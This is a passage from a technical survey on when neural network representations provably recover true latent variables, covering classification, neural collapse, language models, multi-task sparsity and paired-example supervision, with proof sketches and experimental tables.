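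1. Equal predictions give equal log ratios, so (w_a − w_b)ᵀf(x) = (w′_a − w′_b)ᵀf′(x) for every pair of classes.
2. Suppose each representation has M coordinates. Choose M pairs of classes and stack the weight differences as the rows of two square matrices, L and L′. Then L f(x) = L′f′(x).
3. If both matrices are invertible, f(x) = L⁻¹L′f′(x). The matrix L⁻¹L′ doesn't depend on x, so the same linear map relates the two representations for every input.

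The diversity condition is that suitable pairs exist. This requires at least M + 1 classes, because K classes have at most K − 1 linearly independent weight differences. Roeder and colleagues consider the condition mild, since randomly initialised weights almost always satisfy it when there are enough classes. But some standard classifiers have too few classes to meet it. The image classifier ResNet50 has 2,048 coordinates before its head, while the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection give at most 999 independent differences. The remaining directions don't affect the predictions, so two networks can differ there in any way, as with the coordinates appended in the fiber criterion.

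Roeder and colleagues found that the representations of two networks became almost perfectly linearly related during training in a simulation with 18 classes and two-dimensional representations. On a dataset of small photographs, the agreement increased with the amount of data and the size of the network.

None of this involves the true latent variables. Suppose there is one latent variable z and two equally common classes. As in the earlier example with time segments, z is Gaussian with mean zero, and its variance is 1 in one class and 1/3 in the other. The log ratio is then −z² plus a constant. Every optimal classifier with a one-number representation learns z², up to scale and shift, so all training runs agree, but none can distinguish z = 2 from z = −2.

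### When the representation matches the latent variables

Recovery fails in this example because the log ratio isn't linear in z. Reizinger and colleagues make assumptions under which it is:

- There are finitely many classes, all equally common.
- The latent variables form a point z on the unit sphere in d dimensions, so z₁² + … + z_d² = 1.
- Each class c has a centre v_c on the sphere, and its points follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(κv_cᵀz). This resembles a round Gaussian cluster confined to the sphere. The number κ sets how tight the clusters are and is the same for every class.
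- The centres do not all lie in one hyperplane. This requires at least d + 1 classes.
- The mixing function g is continuous and invertible.
- The encoder can be any continuous function with d outputs, the head is linear, and together they reach the population optimum.

The theorem says that the learned representation h(z) = f(g(z)) is then an invertible linear function of z. A compact version of the proof has four steps:

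1. At the optimum, the predicted class probabilities equal the true ones.
2. By Bayes' rule, the true log ratio between classes a and b is κ(v_a − v_b)ᵀz, because the classes are equally common.
3. The network's log ratio is (w_a − w_b)ᵀh(z), so the two expressions are equal for every z and every pair of classes.
4. Choose d pairs whose centre differences are linearly independent, and stack these differences in a matrix V and the weight differences in L. Then L h(z) = κVz. As z moves over the sphere, the right-hand side spans all d dimensions, so L must be invertible and h(z) = κL⁻¹Vz.

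The argument is the same as for two networks, except that the process that generated the data replaces the second network. The diversity of the learned weights now follows from the spread of the true centres, so we don't have to assume it separately.

After step 2, the proof uses only the class probabilities for each z. It therefore also works when the latent variables cause the label, provided an annotator chooses class c with probability proportional to exp(κv_cᵀz). Unlike the auxiliary-variable theorems, it doesn't require the latent variables to be independent within each class.

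The theorem leaves the latent variables mixed across coordinates. Forcing the representation to have length 1 reduces the ambiguity to a rotation or reflection, since no other linear map sends the unit sphere to itself. Linear ICA isn't guaranteed to remove the rotation, because variables whose squares add up to 1 can't be independent.

Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that real classes often differ in frequency. Unequal frequencies add a constant to each log ratio. A head with a bias term for each class could absorb these constants, but the head in the theorem has no bias terms.

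### Simulations that keep and break the assumptions

To test the theorem, Reizinger and colleagues generated latent points, passed them through an invertible neural network, and trained a classifier on the outputs. The standard setting had five dimensions, 100 classes and κ = 10. Each row of the table gives the R² score for recovering z after one change to this setting.

| Setting | R² |
|---|---|
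| Standard | 99.8% |
| 10 dimensions | 97.2% |
| 20 dimensions | 82.1% |
| 10 classes | 97.5% |
| 10,000 classes | 99.8% |
| Looser clusters (κ = 5) | 99.7% |
| Very tight clusters (κ = 50) | 65.5% |
| Normal (Gaussian) classes | 99.6% |
| Laplace classes | 85.4% |

Normal and Laplace classes both violate the stated assumptions, but only the Laplace classes harmed recovery much. Round Gaussian clusters of equal width also have log ratios that are linear in z, so the main steps of the proof still work. A Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and heavy tails, and its log density falls linearly on each side of the peak. In one dimension, with class centres at −1 and 1, the log ratio is |z + 1| − |z − 1|. This grows with z between the centres but stays at 2 beyond z = 1, so z = 2 and z = 5 give the same label probabilities and can't be told apart from the labels. Consistent with this, recovery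 improved when Reizinger and colleagues cut off more of the tails.

Very tight clusters meet every assumption, so the low score there reflects imperfect training. For a point at the centre of one class, the odds against another class centred 60 degrees away are e⁵, or about 150 to 1, when κ = 10, but e²⁵, or about 70 billion to 1, when κ = 50. Getting such extreme odds wrong barely raises the network's loss. Reizinger and colleagues explain that coarse features soon bring the loss close to its minimum, after which random variation between batches of training data obscures the remaining signal. They give the same explanation for the decline in higher dimensions. In related experiments where every training example had its own label, larger batches improved recovery from tight clusters.

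This weakness matters for photographs, where many classes barely overlap. The exact odds, which the theorem relies on, then have little effect on training.

### Benchmarks and photographs

Reizinger and colleagues next trained classifiers on collections of images for which the position, size and other properties of each object are known. They trained the networks only to name the object's category. The table shows how closely linear predictions of other properties correlated with the true values.

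| Collection and property | From raw pixels | From a fully connected network | From a convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| dSprites, size | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Shapes 3D, size | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Cars 3D, elevation | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| MPI 3D (real images), vertical position | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

The encoders made these properties easier to read out linearly, but the theorem doesn't explain why. The dSprites images show squares, ellipses and hearts, and every shape appears equally often at every position. The shape label therefore carries no information about position, and an optimal classifier could discard position. Three classes can also determine at most two numbers per image, while the representations had 512 coordinates. The networks kept more information than they needed to predict their labels, as the smile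 classifier did with baldness and glasses.

For more realistic data, Reizinger and colleagues used ImageNet-X, in which people marked ImageNet photographs for 17 factors, such as unusual brightness, texture or shape. They trained linear probes on two standard classifiers and balanced the examples so that guessing would score 50%. The probes beat guessing for most factors, usually by a significant margin.

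Linear identifiability is a much stronger claim than better-than-chance probe accuracy, since a probe can beat guessing by using a faint or partial trace of a single factor. Probes could detect some factors, including brightness, from raw pixels or an untrained network. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that the annotated factors are probably not the true latent variables. Nelson and colleagues note that the result shows the factors can be linearly decoded, but not clearly that they are disentangled.

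### Neural collapse

The behaviour of heavily trained classifiers seems to contradict the theorem. When training continues after a network classifies every training image correctly, its representations of each class tend to shrink towards a single point. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named this pattern neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) explains that the class averages also move to equal distances and angles from one another, and that the head's weights line up with them. The averages of three classes, for example, would form an equilateral triangle.

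If every picture of a dog has the same representation, no probe can recover the dog's position or size. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) warns that this kind of training loses information needed for dividing an image into its parts, filling in missing areas or generating new images. Under the theorem, however, the encoder recovers z completely, including its variation within each class.

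Part of the answer is that the two results concern different optima. Von Mises–Fisher clusters overlap, so the same observation can come from either of two classes. An encoder can't send it to both class points, so complete collapse is impossible at the population optimum. In a finite training set, though, each image usually appears with a single label, and the loss falls as the model becomes more certain of that label. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) cites a proof that, in certain cases, every optimum of the cross-entropy loss with a penalty on large weights is collapsed. But this proof assumes that the representation of each training image can be set freely, whatever the image contains, so it can't be used to predict how an encoder will represent new images.

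Collapse is less complete on new images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports a network that collapsed on its training photographs but not on test photographs. In several settings, greater collapse during training was associated with worse performance on test data or new tasks.

Even when representations appear to collapse, the remaining variation can preserve distinctions that are absent from the training labels. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of an image dataset into five pairs and trained a network on the merged labels until it converged. They could then reconstruct the original ten classes by clustering the representations, without using the original labels.

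This answers the worry about lost information, but it doesn't restore linear identifiability. An invertible linear map stretches each direction by the same factor everywhere. If the class centres differ along every latent direction, as the theorem requires, such a map can't shrink the variation within classes without also shrinking the gaps between them. So if an encoder makes classes much tighter relative to those gaps than they are in the latent space, it isn't linear in z, even if it preserves all the information. Measuring this tightening on new images would be a useful test of the theorem, but it requires data with known latent variables.

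*Towards understanding neural collapse in supervised contrastive learning* (2023) found that representations from different training runs became more linearly related after collapse began. This would be expected if collapse sends each class to its own corner of the same symmetrical shape in every run, since a rotation or reflection can match the corners. The representations of two fully collapsed networks could match perfectly in this way and still contain no information about variation within a class.

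### Language models as classifiers

A language model that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, is also a classifier. Its input is the preceding text, its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and its last layer is a linear head. The diversity condition is easier to meet here than in image classification. The smallest version of GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens but only 768 coordinates in its last hidden layer. Many texts can also continue in several ways, so the ideal probabilities are often far from 0 and 1.

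Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The models' last hidden layers were more linearly related to each other than three earlier layers were, which is consistent with the theorem. However, the theorem assumes that the representations have equal width and that the models make identical predictions, and neither was true here. Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to earlier layers. If the rest of the network nearly preserves distances, the representations in these layers agree approximately, up to rotations, reflections and shifts.

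*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the equal-width and diversity conditions. In any model of this kind, only part of the representation affects the differences between token scores. The paper proves that two models have the same next-token probabilities exactly when an invertible linear map relates these parts, with a matching relation between their token weights. The rest of the representation can vary freely and nonlinearly. For instance, if every token has the same weight on a model's third coordinate, that coordinate shifts all scores equally, so its value doesn't affect the probabilities.

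This helps explain why some geometric patterns appear in many language models. A well-known example is that the difference between the token vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that the differences are parallel in the effective part exactly when

log [p(easy|s) / p(easiest|s)] = β log [p(lucky|s) / p(luckiest|s)]

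for every text s and some fixed nonzero number β. Since this is a statement about predictions alone, it holds in every model with the same predictions or in none.

A similar result covers linear probes. Suppose the question "Is the text written in English?" is added after a text, and a linear map and a shift turn the model's representation of the original text into what the model needs to answer. A linear probe on the original representation can then reproduce the model's odds of "yes" against "no". If this linear relation involves only the effective part of the representation, every model with the same predictions has a corresponding linear relation.

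Researchers also see parallel differences in the full representations, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may happen to hold, or that the architecture or training method may make such solutions more likely. They also point out that real models can't match the distribution of text exactly. For example, a softmax gives every possible sequence a nonzero probability, although some sequences never occur.

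Their results make no claim about latent concepts and would apply equally to patterns among meaningless strings. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, do try to connect the representation to concepts. They assume that discrete concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate both the text x and the next token, and that these two are independent once the concepts are fixed. The concepts can depend on one another in any way. Under further conditions, the theorem states that

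f(x) ≈ A ℓ(x) + b,

where ℓ(x) lists the log probability of every possible combination of concepts, given the text.

The matrix A has one row for each coordinate of the representation and one column for each combination of concepts. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, so a model with a few thousand coordinates can't have an invertible A. The theorem shows that the representation depends linearly on these log probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee that they can be recovered from the representation.

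The other conditions are also demanding. The text and next token together must almost determine the concepts, but the distribution of concepts can change only slightly across the tokens used to satisfy the diversity condition. Each of these tokens must therefore carry little information about the concepts, which makes many ordinary tokens unsuitable. "Bonjour", for example, strongly suggests that the text is in French.

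Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on three families of language models, using word pairs that differ in one of 27 concepts. For each concept, they compared the difference between the paired representations with the weights of a linear classifier. As predicted, the two directions aligned for the same concept and much less for different ones. But they trained each classifier on the same pairs that supplied the differences, which would produce much of the alignment by itself. Directions for different concepts would also tend to be nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions, whether or not the theorem applied.

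## How many tasks does it take to separate individual concepts?

Ordinary classification recovers the latent variables up to a linear map at best, so each learned coordinate may still mix several concepts. *DSReg* (2026) notes that this is a problem for control. If every coordinate mixes an object's position with the lighting, adjusting one coordinate changes both.

Training one encoder on several tasks, each with its own head, can separate the concepts. The theorems require anywhere from one task to infinitely many, depending on their other assumptions.

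### As many tasks as latent variables

Ahuja and colleagues use the model introduced earlier, y = Γz + noise, with one row of Γ for each task. Suppose there are d latent variables and d tasks, and no row of Γ is a weighted sum of the others. The network predicts Θf(x), where f is the shared encoder and the invertible matrix Θ holds the weights of the heads.

1. The noise has mean zero and is independent of z. The expected squared error is therefore the average of ‖Γz − Θf(x)‖² plus a constant, and the optimal network has Θf(x) = Γz.
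2. Multiplying by Θ⁻¹ gives f(x) = Θ⁻¹Γz, so the representation is an invertible linear map of z.
3. Suppose the latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian, and training also forces the learned coordinates to be independent. By the theorem of Darmois and Skitovich, each learned coordinate then contains only one latent variable, which gives recovery up to order and scale.

The same argument works for yes-or-no labels. The optimal network gives the true probability of a yes for every task, and equal probabilities imply equal weighted sums.

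When the mixing is nonlinear, assuming independence still leaves infinitely many false solutions. Here the labels give d weighted sums of the latent variables, so independence is needed only to undo a linear mixing. This depends on the labels being linear in z. For example, the latent variables might be the width and height of a rectangle, and the two tasks might be to estimate its perimeter and its area. The perimeter is a weighted sum of width and height, but the area is their product. A network can fit both labels perfectly with a representation that contains only the perimeter and the area, and no linear map turns these into width and height.

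Only linearly independent tasks count toward the number needed to separate concepts. Labels for hue, size, and hue plus size make three tasks, but only two count because the third is the sum of the others.

If the latent variables are independent Gaussians, extra tasks can't remove the rotation. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) proves a similar limit for linear tasks on Gaussian observations. The tasks determine the subspace the concepts lie in, but not a particular set of axes within it. The paper also shows why a learner needs to know which task each label belongs to. In its model, the task weights average to zero, so when all tasks are pooled, the average product of observation and label is also zero and reveals nothing about the concepts.

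The linear step doesn't require the latents to be independent or non-Gaussian. Chen, Horwood and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations*, prove this step for regression with d linearly independent tasks, provided the representation varies in every direction. Vafidis and Bhargava (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, study networks that gather noisy evidence over time and answer several yes-or-no questions about it. They show that accurate answers to enough questions implicitly specify the latent coordinates when a flat boundary in latent space separates yes from no for each question.

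### A single task

With fewer than d tasks, the labels determine fewer than d weighted sums, so separating the concepts depends more on assuming they are independent. Ahuja and colleagues prove that even one task can be enough, under much stronger assumptions.

Let u_i be latent variable i's contribution to the label y, which is its value times its weight, so that y = u₁ + … + u_d + noise. The theorem assumes that no weight is zero and that the contributions are independent and identically distributed. Training must make the learned coordinates v₁, …, v_d independent and identically distributed too, and the head adds them up.

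1. At the optimum, the learned coordinates and the true contributions have the same sum for every input.
2. When a sum consists of d independent and identically distributed terms, its distribution determines the distribution of each term. Every v_i therefore has the same distribution as every u_i. Without identical distributions this step would fail, because a sum with variance 4 could come from two terms with variance 2 each or from terms with variances 1 and 3.
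3. The theorem assumes that the log density of each contribution is a polynomial of high degree p. For large values the highest power dominates, and the densities of u and v can match only if the largest u equals the largest v. Repeating the argument for the second largest value, and so on, shows that v is a reordering of u.

The degree has to be high because, roughly, the map from u to v must preserve the sum of the absolute values, the sum of their squares, and so on up to the power p. For two variables, the first two sums are enough to determine the absolute values. For example, if the absolute values add up to 4 and their squares add up to 10, they must be 3 and 1. In general, d variables need d sums, so p must grow at least in proportion to d.

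In the earlier example with three Gaussian variables and one label, the Gaussian log density has degree 2. This is too low to rule out the 60-degree rotation, which preserves both the sum of the coordinates and the sum of their squares. The rotation takes the point (1, 0, 0) to (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), whose cubes add up to 5/9 instead of 1, so a density that depended on third powers could have ruled it out.

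Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that these are strong assumptions. For the contributions to be identical, the label must weight hue twice as heavily as size if hue varies half as much, and the two distributions must have the same shape. The encoder must also satisfy smoothness conditions. The proof relies on contributions as large as p², but the stated assumption guarantees a range of only about 1.4p, so the theorem seems to need a wider range than the one assumed. If there are several tasks but fewer than d, only one has to meet the assumptions.

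### Training first and unmixing afterwards

Keeping learned coordinates independent during training is hard, so Ahuja and colleagues train the network normally and then apply linear ICA to its representation. They prove that this also recovers the latent variables up to order and scale when there are d tasks, but for fewer tasks they have only experimental results.

The experiments used 16, 24 or 50 latent variables, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, mixed by an invertible neural network. The number of tasks was half, three quarters or all of the number of latent variables. The experiments compared the ICA method with the untreated representation and with principal component analysis, which makes coordinates uncorrelated but can't determine the remaining rotation.

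ICA gave a clearly higher MCC for regression at all three sizes, even with half as many tasks as latent variables. All three methods predicted the labels about equally well. The gains were smaller for yes-or-no labels. ICA didn't help for 24 latent variables with only 12 tasks, and it didn't help at all for 50 latent variables. Ahuja and colleagues attribute this to training, since the theorem requires the best possible predictor and the classifiers did not reach it.

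Few tasks may be enough here because the latent variables are binary. Sixteen binary variables have 65,536 combinations, and a weighted sum with random weights almost always takes a different value for each. In principle, a single noiseless task could therefore determine all 16 variables. If the 16 variables were continuous, eight weighted sums would leave eight dimensions undetermined.

### When each task uses only a few concepts

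Linear ICA fails when concepts are strongly dependent, as many real ones are. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) replaces independence with the assumption that each task depends on only some of the concepts.

Suppose one task's label is z₁ and another's is z₂. If the representation is z itself, the heads have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating the representation by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example, gives z₁ = (ẑ₁ + ẑ₂)/√2 and z₂ = (ẑ₂ − ẑ₁)/√2, so their weights become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The predictions are the same, but each head now needs two nonzero weights instead of one. A preference for sparse heads (those with few nonzero weights) therefore selects the unrotated representation, whether or not z₁ and z₂ are independent.

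Preferring sparse heads is misleading if the tasks aren't sparse in the true concepts. For example, if the two labels are z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, each head needs two weights with the true representation but only one with a representation rotated by 45°.

The theorem of Lachapelle and colleagues assumes that the heads are linear and that there are enough varied tasks for linear identifiability. It adds three conditions:

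- For every concept, the tasks that don't use it must together use all the other concepts.
- Tasks that use the same concepts must weight them in sufficiently varied ways.
- Each learned head may use no more coordinates than the true head uses concepts.

The representation is then correct up to the order and scale of the concepts. The theorem allows dependent concepts. It must be possible to calculate the concepts from the observation, but the observation doesn't have to determine every other detail of how it arose.

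The proof starts from the linear relation between z and ẑ, in which each concept is a weighted sum of learned coordinates.

1. Because the relation is invertible, each concept can have its own partner, a learned coordinate that appears in its weighted sum.
2. A task that uses a concept also needs the partner coordinate, unless the weights happen to cancel. Varied weights make such cancellation infinitely unlikely.
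3. Each task therefore needs at least as many coordinates as concepts. Since the head may not use more, a task that doesn't use a concept can't use that concept's partner either.
4. Suppose the partner of hue also appeared in the weighted sum for size. Some task uses size but not hue, and it would need hue's partner, which step 3 rules out. Each coordinate therefore belongs to a single concept.

Lachapelle and colleagues show with an example that varied weights are necessary. Suppose there are only three tasks, with labels z₁ + z₂, z₁ + z₃ and z₂ + z₃, and the learned coordinates satisfy

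z₁ = 3ẑ₁ − ẑ₂ − ẑ₃,

z₂ = −ẑ₁ + ẑ₂ + 3ẑ₃,

z₃ = ẑ₁ + 3ẑ₂ + ẑ₃.

The labels are then 2ẑ₁ + 2ẑ₃, 4ẑ₁ + 2ẑ₂ and 4ẑ₂ + 4ẑ₃. Each head still uses two coordinates, as it did with the true concepts, even though each true concept is now a mixture of all three learned coordinates. A fourth task with label 2z₁ + z₂ would reveal this mixing, because the label equals 5ẑ₁ − ẑ₂ + ẑ₃ and so needs three nonzero weights instead of two.

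No finite set of weights satisfies the theorem's condition, which formally assumes infinitely many tasks. The condition on which concepts the tasks use is easier to meet. If each of m concepts appears in a task independently with probability p, Lachapelle and colleagues show that the condition fails after T tasks with probability at most

m(m − 1)(1 − p(1 − p))ᵀ.

For six concepts that each appear in half the tasks, 30 tasks bring this bound down to about 0.5%. For 100 concepts that each appear in 5% of tasks, it takes about 300.

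### Learning sparse heads

Penalising the number of nonzero weights makes training intractable, so Lachapelle and colleagues penalise the size of the weights instead. Training has an inner level, where each task fits its own sparse head to the current representation, and an outer level, where the encoder changes so that these heads predict better. The method also has to fix the scale of the representation, because otherwise the network could make the penalty negligible by scaling up the coordinates and shrinking the weights.

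The experiments used 3D Shapes, a collection of computer-generated pictures with six known factors, including the hues of the floor, wall and object. Each task used each factor with probability one half and had 50 labelled examples, and new tasks were generated throughout training. With uncorrelated factors, the sparse method reached an MCC of 0.99, compared with 0.63 without any penalty. With strongly correlated factors (a correlation setting of 0.9), it scored 0.96, while the best result with a penalty on squared weights, which doesn't favour zeros, was 0.79. Applying linear ICA to the representation worked much worse when correlations were strong.

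The method still worked under some violations of the theory's assumptions. When tasks always used the factors in fixed pairs, so that no task could separate the members of a pair, the MCC remained fairly high. The method also did well when every task used every factor but gave many of them small weights. When all six factors mattered with no such pattern, it did worse than the penalty on squared weights.

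A user still has to choose the strength of the penalty. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that accuracy on new data can't guide this choice, because a mixed representation can predict just as well as a separated one.

Separated concepts do have a practical advantage when a new task has little data. In a simulation with 100 features, only five of which affected the label, a sparse regression on the true features explained more than half the variance after 25 examples. The same regression on a rotated copy of the features explained almost none. The regression on the true features reached the best possible score after 50 examples, while the one on the rotated features needed 150.

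On miniImageNet, a collection of photographs for testing how well models learn new classes from a few examples, heads with a sparsity of around 30% were about as accurate as dense ones. This experiment doesn't test whether the method recovers the true concepts, since they are unknown, and the theorem doesn't directly cover the version of the method used.

### When the number of concepts is unknown

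The theorem assumes that the representation has exactly as many coordinates as there are concepts. If it has more, sparse heads don't prevent duplicates. An encoder could store hue twice, for example, with some tasks using one copy and others using the second.

In *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning*, Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues (2023) combine the sparsity penalty with a second penalty that encourages tasks to reuse the same coordinates. They trained networks with six coordinates on pictures, using tasks that depended on three factors. The DCI score measures, out of 100, the extent to which each learned coordinate relates to only one factor. It was 27.8 without penalties, 71.9 with sparsity alone and 98.8 with both. When the sharing penalty was too strong, it merged coordinates that should have stayed separate.

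*On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) found that sharing layers between tasks seemed to encourage disentanglement by itself. Fumero and colleagues' later results suggest that this effect is unreliable. On four image collections, multi-task networks without penalties had DCI scores between 17 and 61. Adding the two penalties raised the scores to between 56 and 92 and changed accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points in every case.

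Fumero and colleagues' theorem allows each label to be a nonlinear function of its concepts, but assumes that the concepts are independent. It is enough for each concept to have pairs of tasks that share only that concept. The proof shows that the data determine the concepts up to order and one-variable functions, but it doesn't show that training with the two penalties will find them. They expect the assumptions to fail on real data, and measure accuracy there instead. On Waterbirds, for example, accuracy on landbirds over water rose from 52% to 73%.

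### Causes in one task, effects in another

Chen and colleagues use a different kind of variation between tasks. In their model, every latent variable is either a cause or an effect of the label in each task, and its role can change from task to task. For example, fever is an effect of the label when the task is to predict infection, but a cause of the label when the task is to predict heart rate.

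The method first trains a shared encoder with linear heads, which recovers the latent variables up to a linear map. A second model then estimates that map, assuming that causes have a standard Gaussian distribution, while the mean of an effect depends on the label and its variance may differ from a cause's. The latent variables' distributions therefore change with the task and label, and these changes make it possible to separate the variables, much as in the iVAE. With d latent variables, the theorem guarantees recovery up to order and scale if there are 2d + 1 sufficiently different combinations of task and label. Each latent variable must be a cause in some tasks and an effect in others, since otherwise its variance would never change.

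The second model also treats the causes as independent once the label is fixed, which is generally false when the causes jointly determine the label. This approximation did little harm in simulations that generated labels from their causes. With 200 tasks and up to 50 linearly mixed latent variables, the MCC was about 0.99 or higher. With 500 tasks and nonlinear mixtures of 20 latent variables, it ranged from 0.84 to 0.98, while an iVAE that also received the task scored between 0.56 and 0.80.

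Chen and colleagues contrast these numbers with the more than 100,000 tasks used in the experiments on sparse heads. But that figure comes from how those experiments generated tasks, so it isn't evidence that sparse methods need so many.

They also trained networks to predict 80 properties of 21,263 superconductors from their chemical formulas. The true latent variables are unknown, so the table shows the MCC between two training runs, averaged over pairs from five runs.

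| Coordinates in the representation | Agreement after a linear map | Agreement between single coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 40 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| 80 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Chen and colleagues infer that the 80 properties amount to at most 10 to 20 independent tasks. A dataset may therefore support far fewer latent variables than it has labels.

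### Recent extensions and a comparison

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) adapts the sparse-task proof of Lachapelle and colleagues to reward models, which score language models' answers. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) has the less demanding goal of recovering a task's relevant variables as a group, without mixing in any others. This is enough for a user who wants to discard irrelevant information but doesn't need to name each concept.

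The table compares the main routes for d latent variables.

| Route | Latent variables | Tasks | Heads | What training recovers at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder only | Vary in every direction | d linearly independent tasks | Linear | z up to a linear map |
| Shared encoder, then linear ICA | Independent, non-Gaussian | d linearly independent tasks | Linear | z up to order and scale |
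| One task with independent coordinates | Independent, with identically distributed contributions and a log density of high degree | One that uses every latent variable | A sum | z up to order and scale |
| Sparse heads | May be dependent | Infinitely many, with varied weights and varied subsets of concepts | Linear, no denser than the true heads | z up to order and scale |
| Sparse and shared features | Independent; number may be unknown | Many, with overlapping subsets of concepts | May be nonlinear in the theorem; linear in practice | z up to order and one-variable functions, but with no guarantee for the training method |
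| Changing causes and effects | Gaussian causes; effects that depend on the label | d linearly independent tasks, with 2d + 1 varied combinations of task and label | Linear | z up to order and scale |

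## What do paired examples and class comparisons guarantee?

Every task in a multi-task method needs its own labels, and some concepts are hard to label. Few people could name a style of glasses, for example, but anyone can collect photographs of different people wearing the same pair. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, analyse three kinds of supervision that ask less of an annotator than a label for every concept:

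- In restricted labelling, the annotator labels some concepts and ignores the rest.
- In match pairing, the annotator supplies pairs of examples that share a concept's value, such as two objects of the same size, without stating the value.
- In rank pairing, the annotator states which of two examples has the higher value, such as which object is larger. This works only for concepts with a single ordered scale.

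A generative model then learns to produce pictures and annotations with the same distribution as the real ones. To match the distribution of the annotator's size pairs, the model generates pairs of pictures that share the value of one coordinate, ẑ₁, and differ in the others.

### Supervising one concept

Suppose each picture shows one object that varies in size, shape and colour, and a developer wants ẑ₁ to represent size. Shu and colleagues divide disentanglement into two properties:

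- ẑ₁ is consistent with size if the size stays the same whenever ẑ₁ does, however the other coordinates change.
- ẑ₁ is restricted to size if changing ẑ₁ alone changes nothing except the size.

If ẑ₁ determines the object's size but raising ẑ₁ also makes the object redder, ẑ₁ is consistent but not restricted. If ẑ₁ changes only the size but ẑ₂ also changes the size, ẑ₁ is restricted but not consistent.

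All three kinds of supervision guarantee consistency. In match pairing, the two real objects in a pair always have the same size. A model that fits the pairs perfectly must therefore generate objects of equal size whenever they share the same value of ẑ₁, so the other coordinates can't affect size.

None of the three guarantees restrictiveness. Shu and colleagues prove this with a rotation, which we can illustrate with pictures of a ball on a round table. The ball is equally likely to be anywhere on the table, and its hue, an angle on the colour wheel, is independent of its position. A model can set ẑ₁ to the correct hue and also rotate the ball's position about the table's centre by the same angle. Rotation leaves the distribution of positions unchanged, so the model fits the pictures and the hue labels perfectly. But changing ẑ₁ by 90 degrees changes the hue and also moves the ball a quarter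 of the way around the table.

In practice, Shu and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two properties across 864 models trained on 3D Shapes, each supervised for only one of them. They attribute this to tendencies of the models that they can't explain, and suspect that the correlation has led researchers to believe that labelling a concept is enough to disentangle it.

### Combining several kinds of pairs

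Supervising every concept guarantees full separation. For example, an annotator could supply some pairs that share size, some that share shape and some that share colour.

1. By consistency, size depends only on ẑ₁ and colour depends only on ẑ₃.
2. Changing ẑ₂ alone therefore affects neither size nor colour, so ẑ₂ is restricted to shape.
3. The pairs that share shape make ẑ₂ consistent with shape, so it has both properties.

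The same argument covers the other two coordinates, which gives component-wise identifiability.

Pairs can also share several concepts at once. If some pairs share size and shape, shape depends only on ẑ₁ and ẑ₂. If others share shape and colour, shape depends only on ẑ₂ and ẑ₃. With both kinds of pair, shape depends only on ẑ₂.

This intersection rule allows correlated concepts, but it can fail when concepts always occur together. Suppose size, brightness and hue each range from 0 to 1, and every object is either small and dim (both values below 0.4) or large and bright (both above 0.6). Hue is spread evenly in both groups. Two pictures that differ in only one concept always come from the same group, so a model could reverse the hue scale for large, bright objects and still fit every such pair. The rule therefore requires that any two examples can be connected by a series of changes, each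 to one set of concepts, without leaving the range of the data. Pairs that share only hue would also rule out the reversal, because some contain one object from each group.

The proofs assume the pairs contain no mistakes. If some "same size" pairs differ in size, a model in which ẑ₁ is exactly the size can't reproduce them, so ẑ₁ may represent something else in the best-fitting model. Developers can at least test consistency without knowing any true values, by encoding new, carefully checked pairs and measuring how much ẑ₁ differs within each pair.

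### Pairs with unknown differences

Two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm differ in only some ways, and usually nobody records which. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) prove that such pairs can be enough for component-wise identifiability. They assume d independent, continuous concepts with identical distributions and a smooth, invertible mixing function. They also assume that exactly k concepts change in each pair, and that the learner knows k but not which concepts changed.

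The intersection rule explains the result. The learned model must leave d − k coordinates unchanged in every pair. For pairs that share a given set of concepts, these coordinates can depend only on that set. Pairs that share a different set must leave a different group of coordinates unchanged, because otherwise the same d − k coordinates would depend only on the concepts common to both sets, which are too few to determine them. A coordinate that stays unchanged for both sets depends only on the concepts they have in common. With three concepts and one change per pair, the shared sets are {size, shape}, {shape, colour} and {size, colour}. Any two of these sets have exactly one concept in common, so a coordinate that stays unchanged for both depends only on that concept.

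The theorem requires that, for every concept, two randomly drawn shared sets can overlap in that concept alone. If k of the d concepts change in each pair, any two shared sets have at least d − 2k concepts in common. With six concepts, the condition therefore holds only if at least three change. This seems stricter than necessary, since intersecting more than two sets can isolate a concept when fewer change.

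The experiments support this, because sparser changes worked better. Locatello and colleagues trained autoencoders that estimate which coordinates a pair of images shares and average those coordinates' values across the two images. The table compares the autoencoders' median DCI scores, again out of 100.

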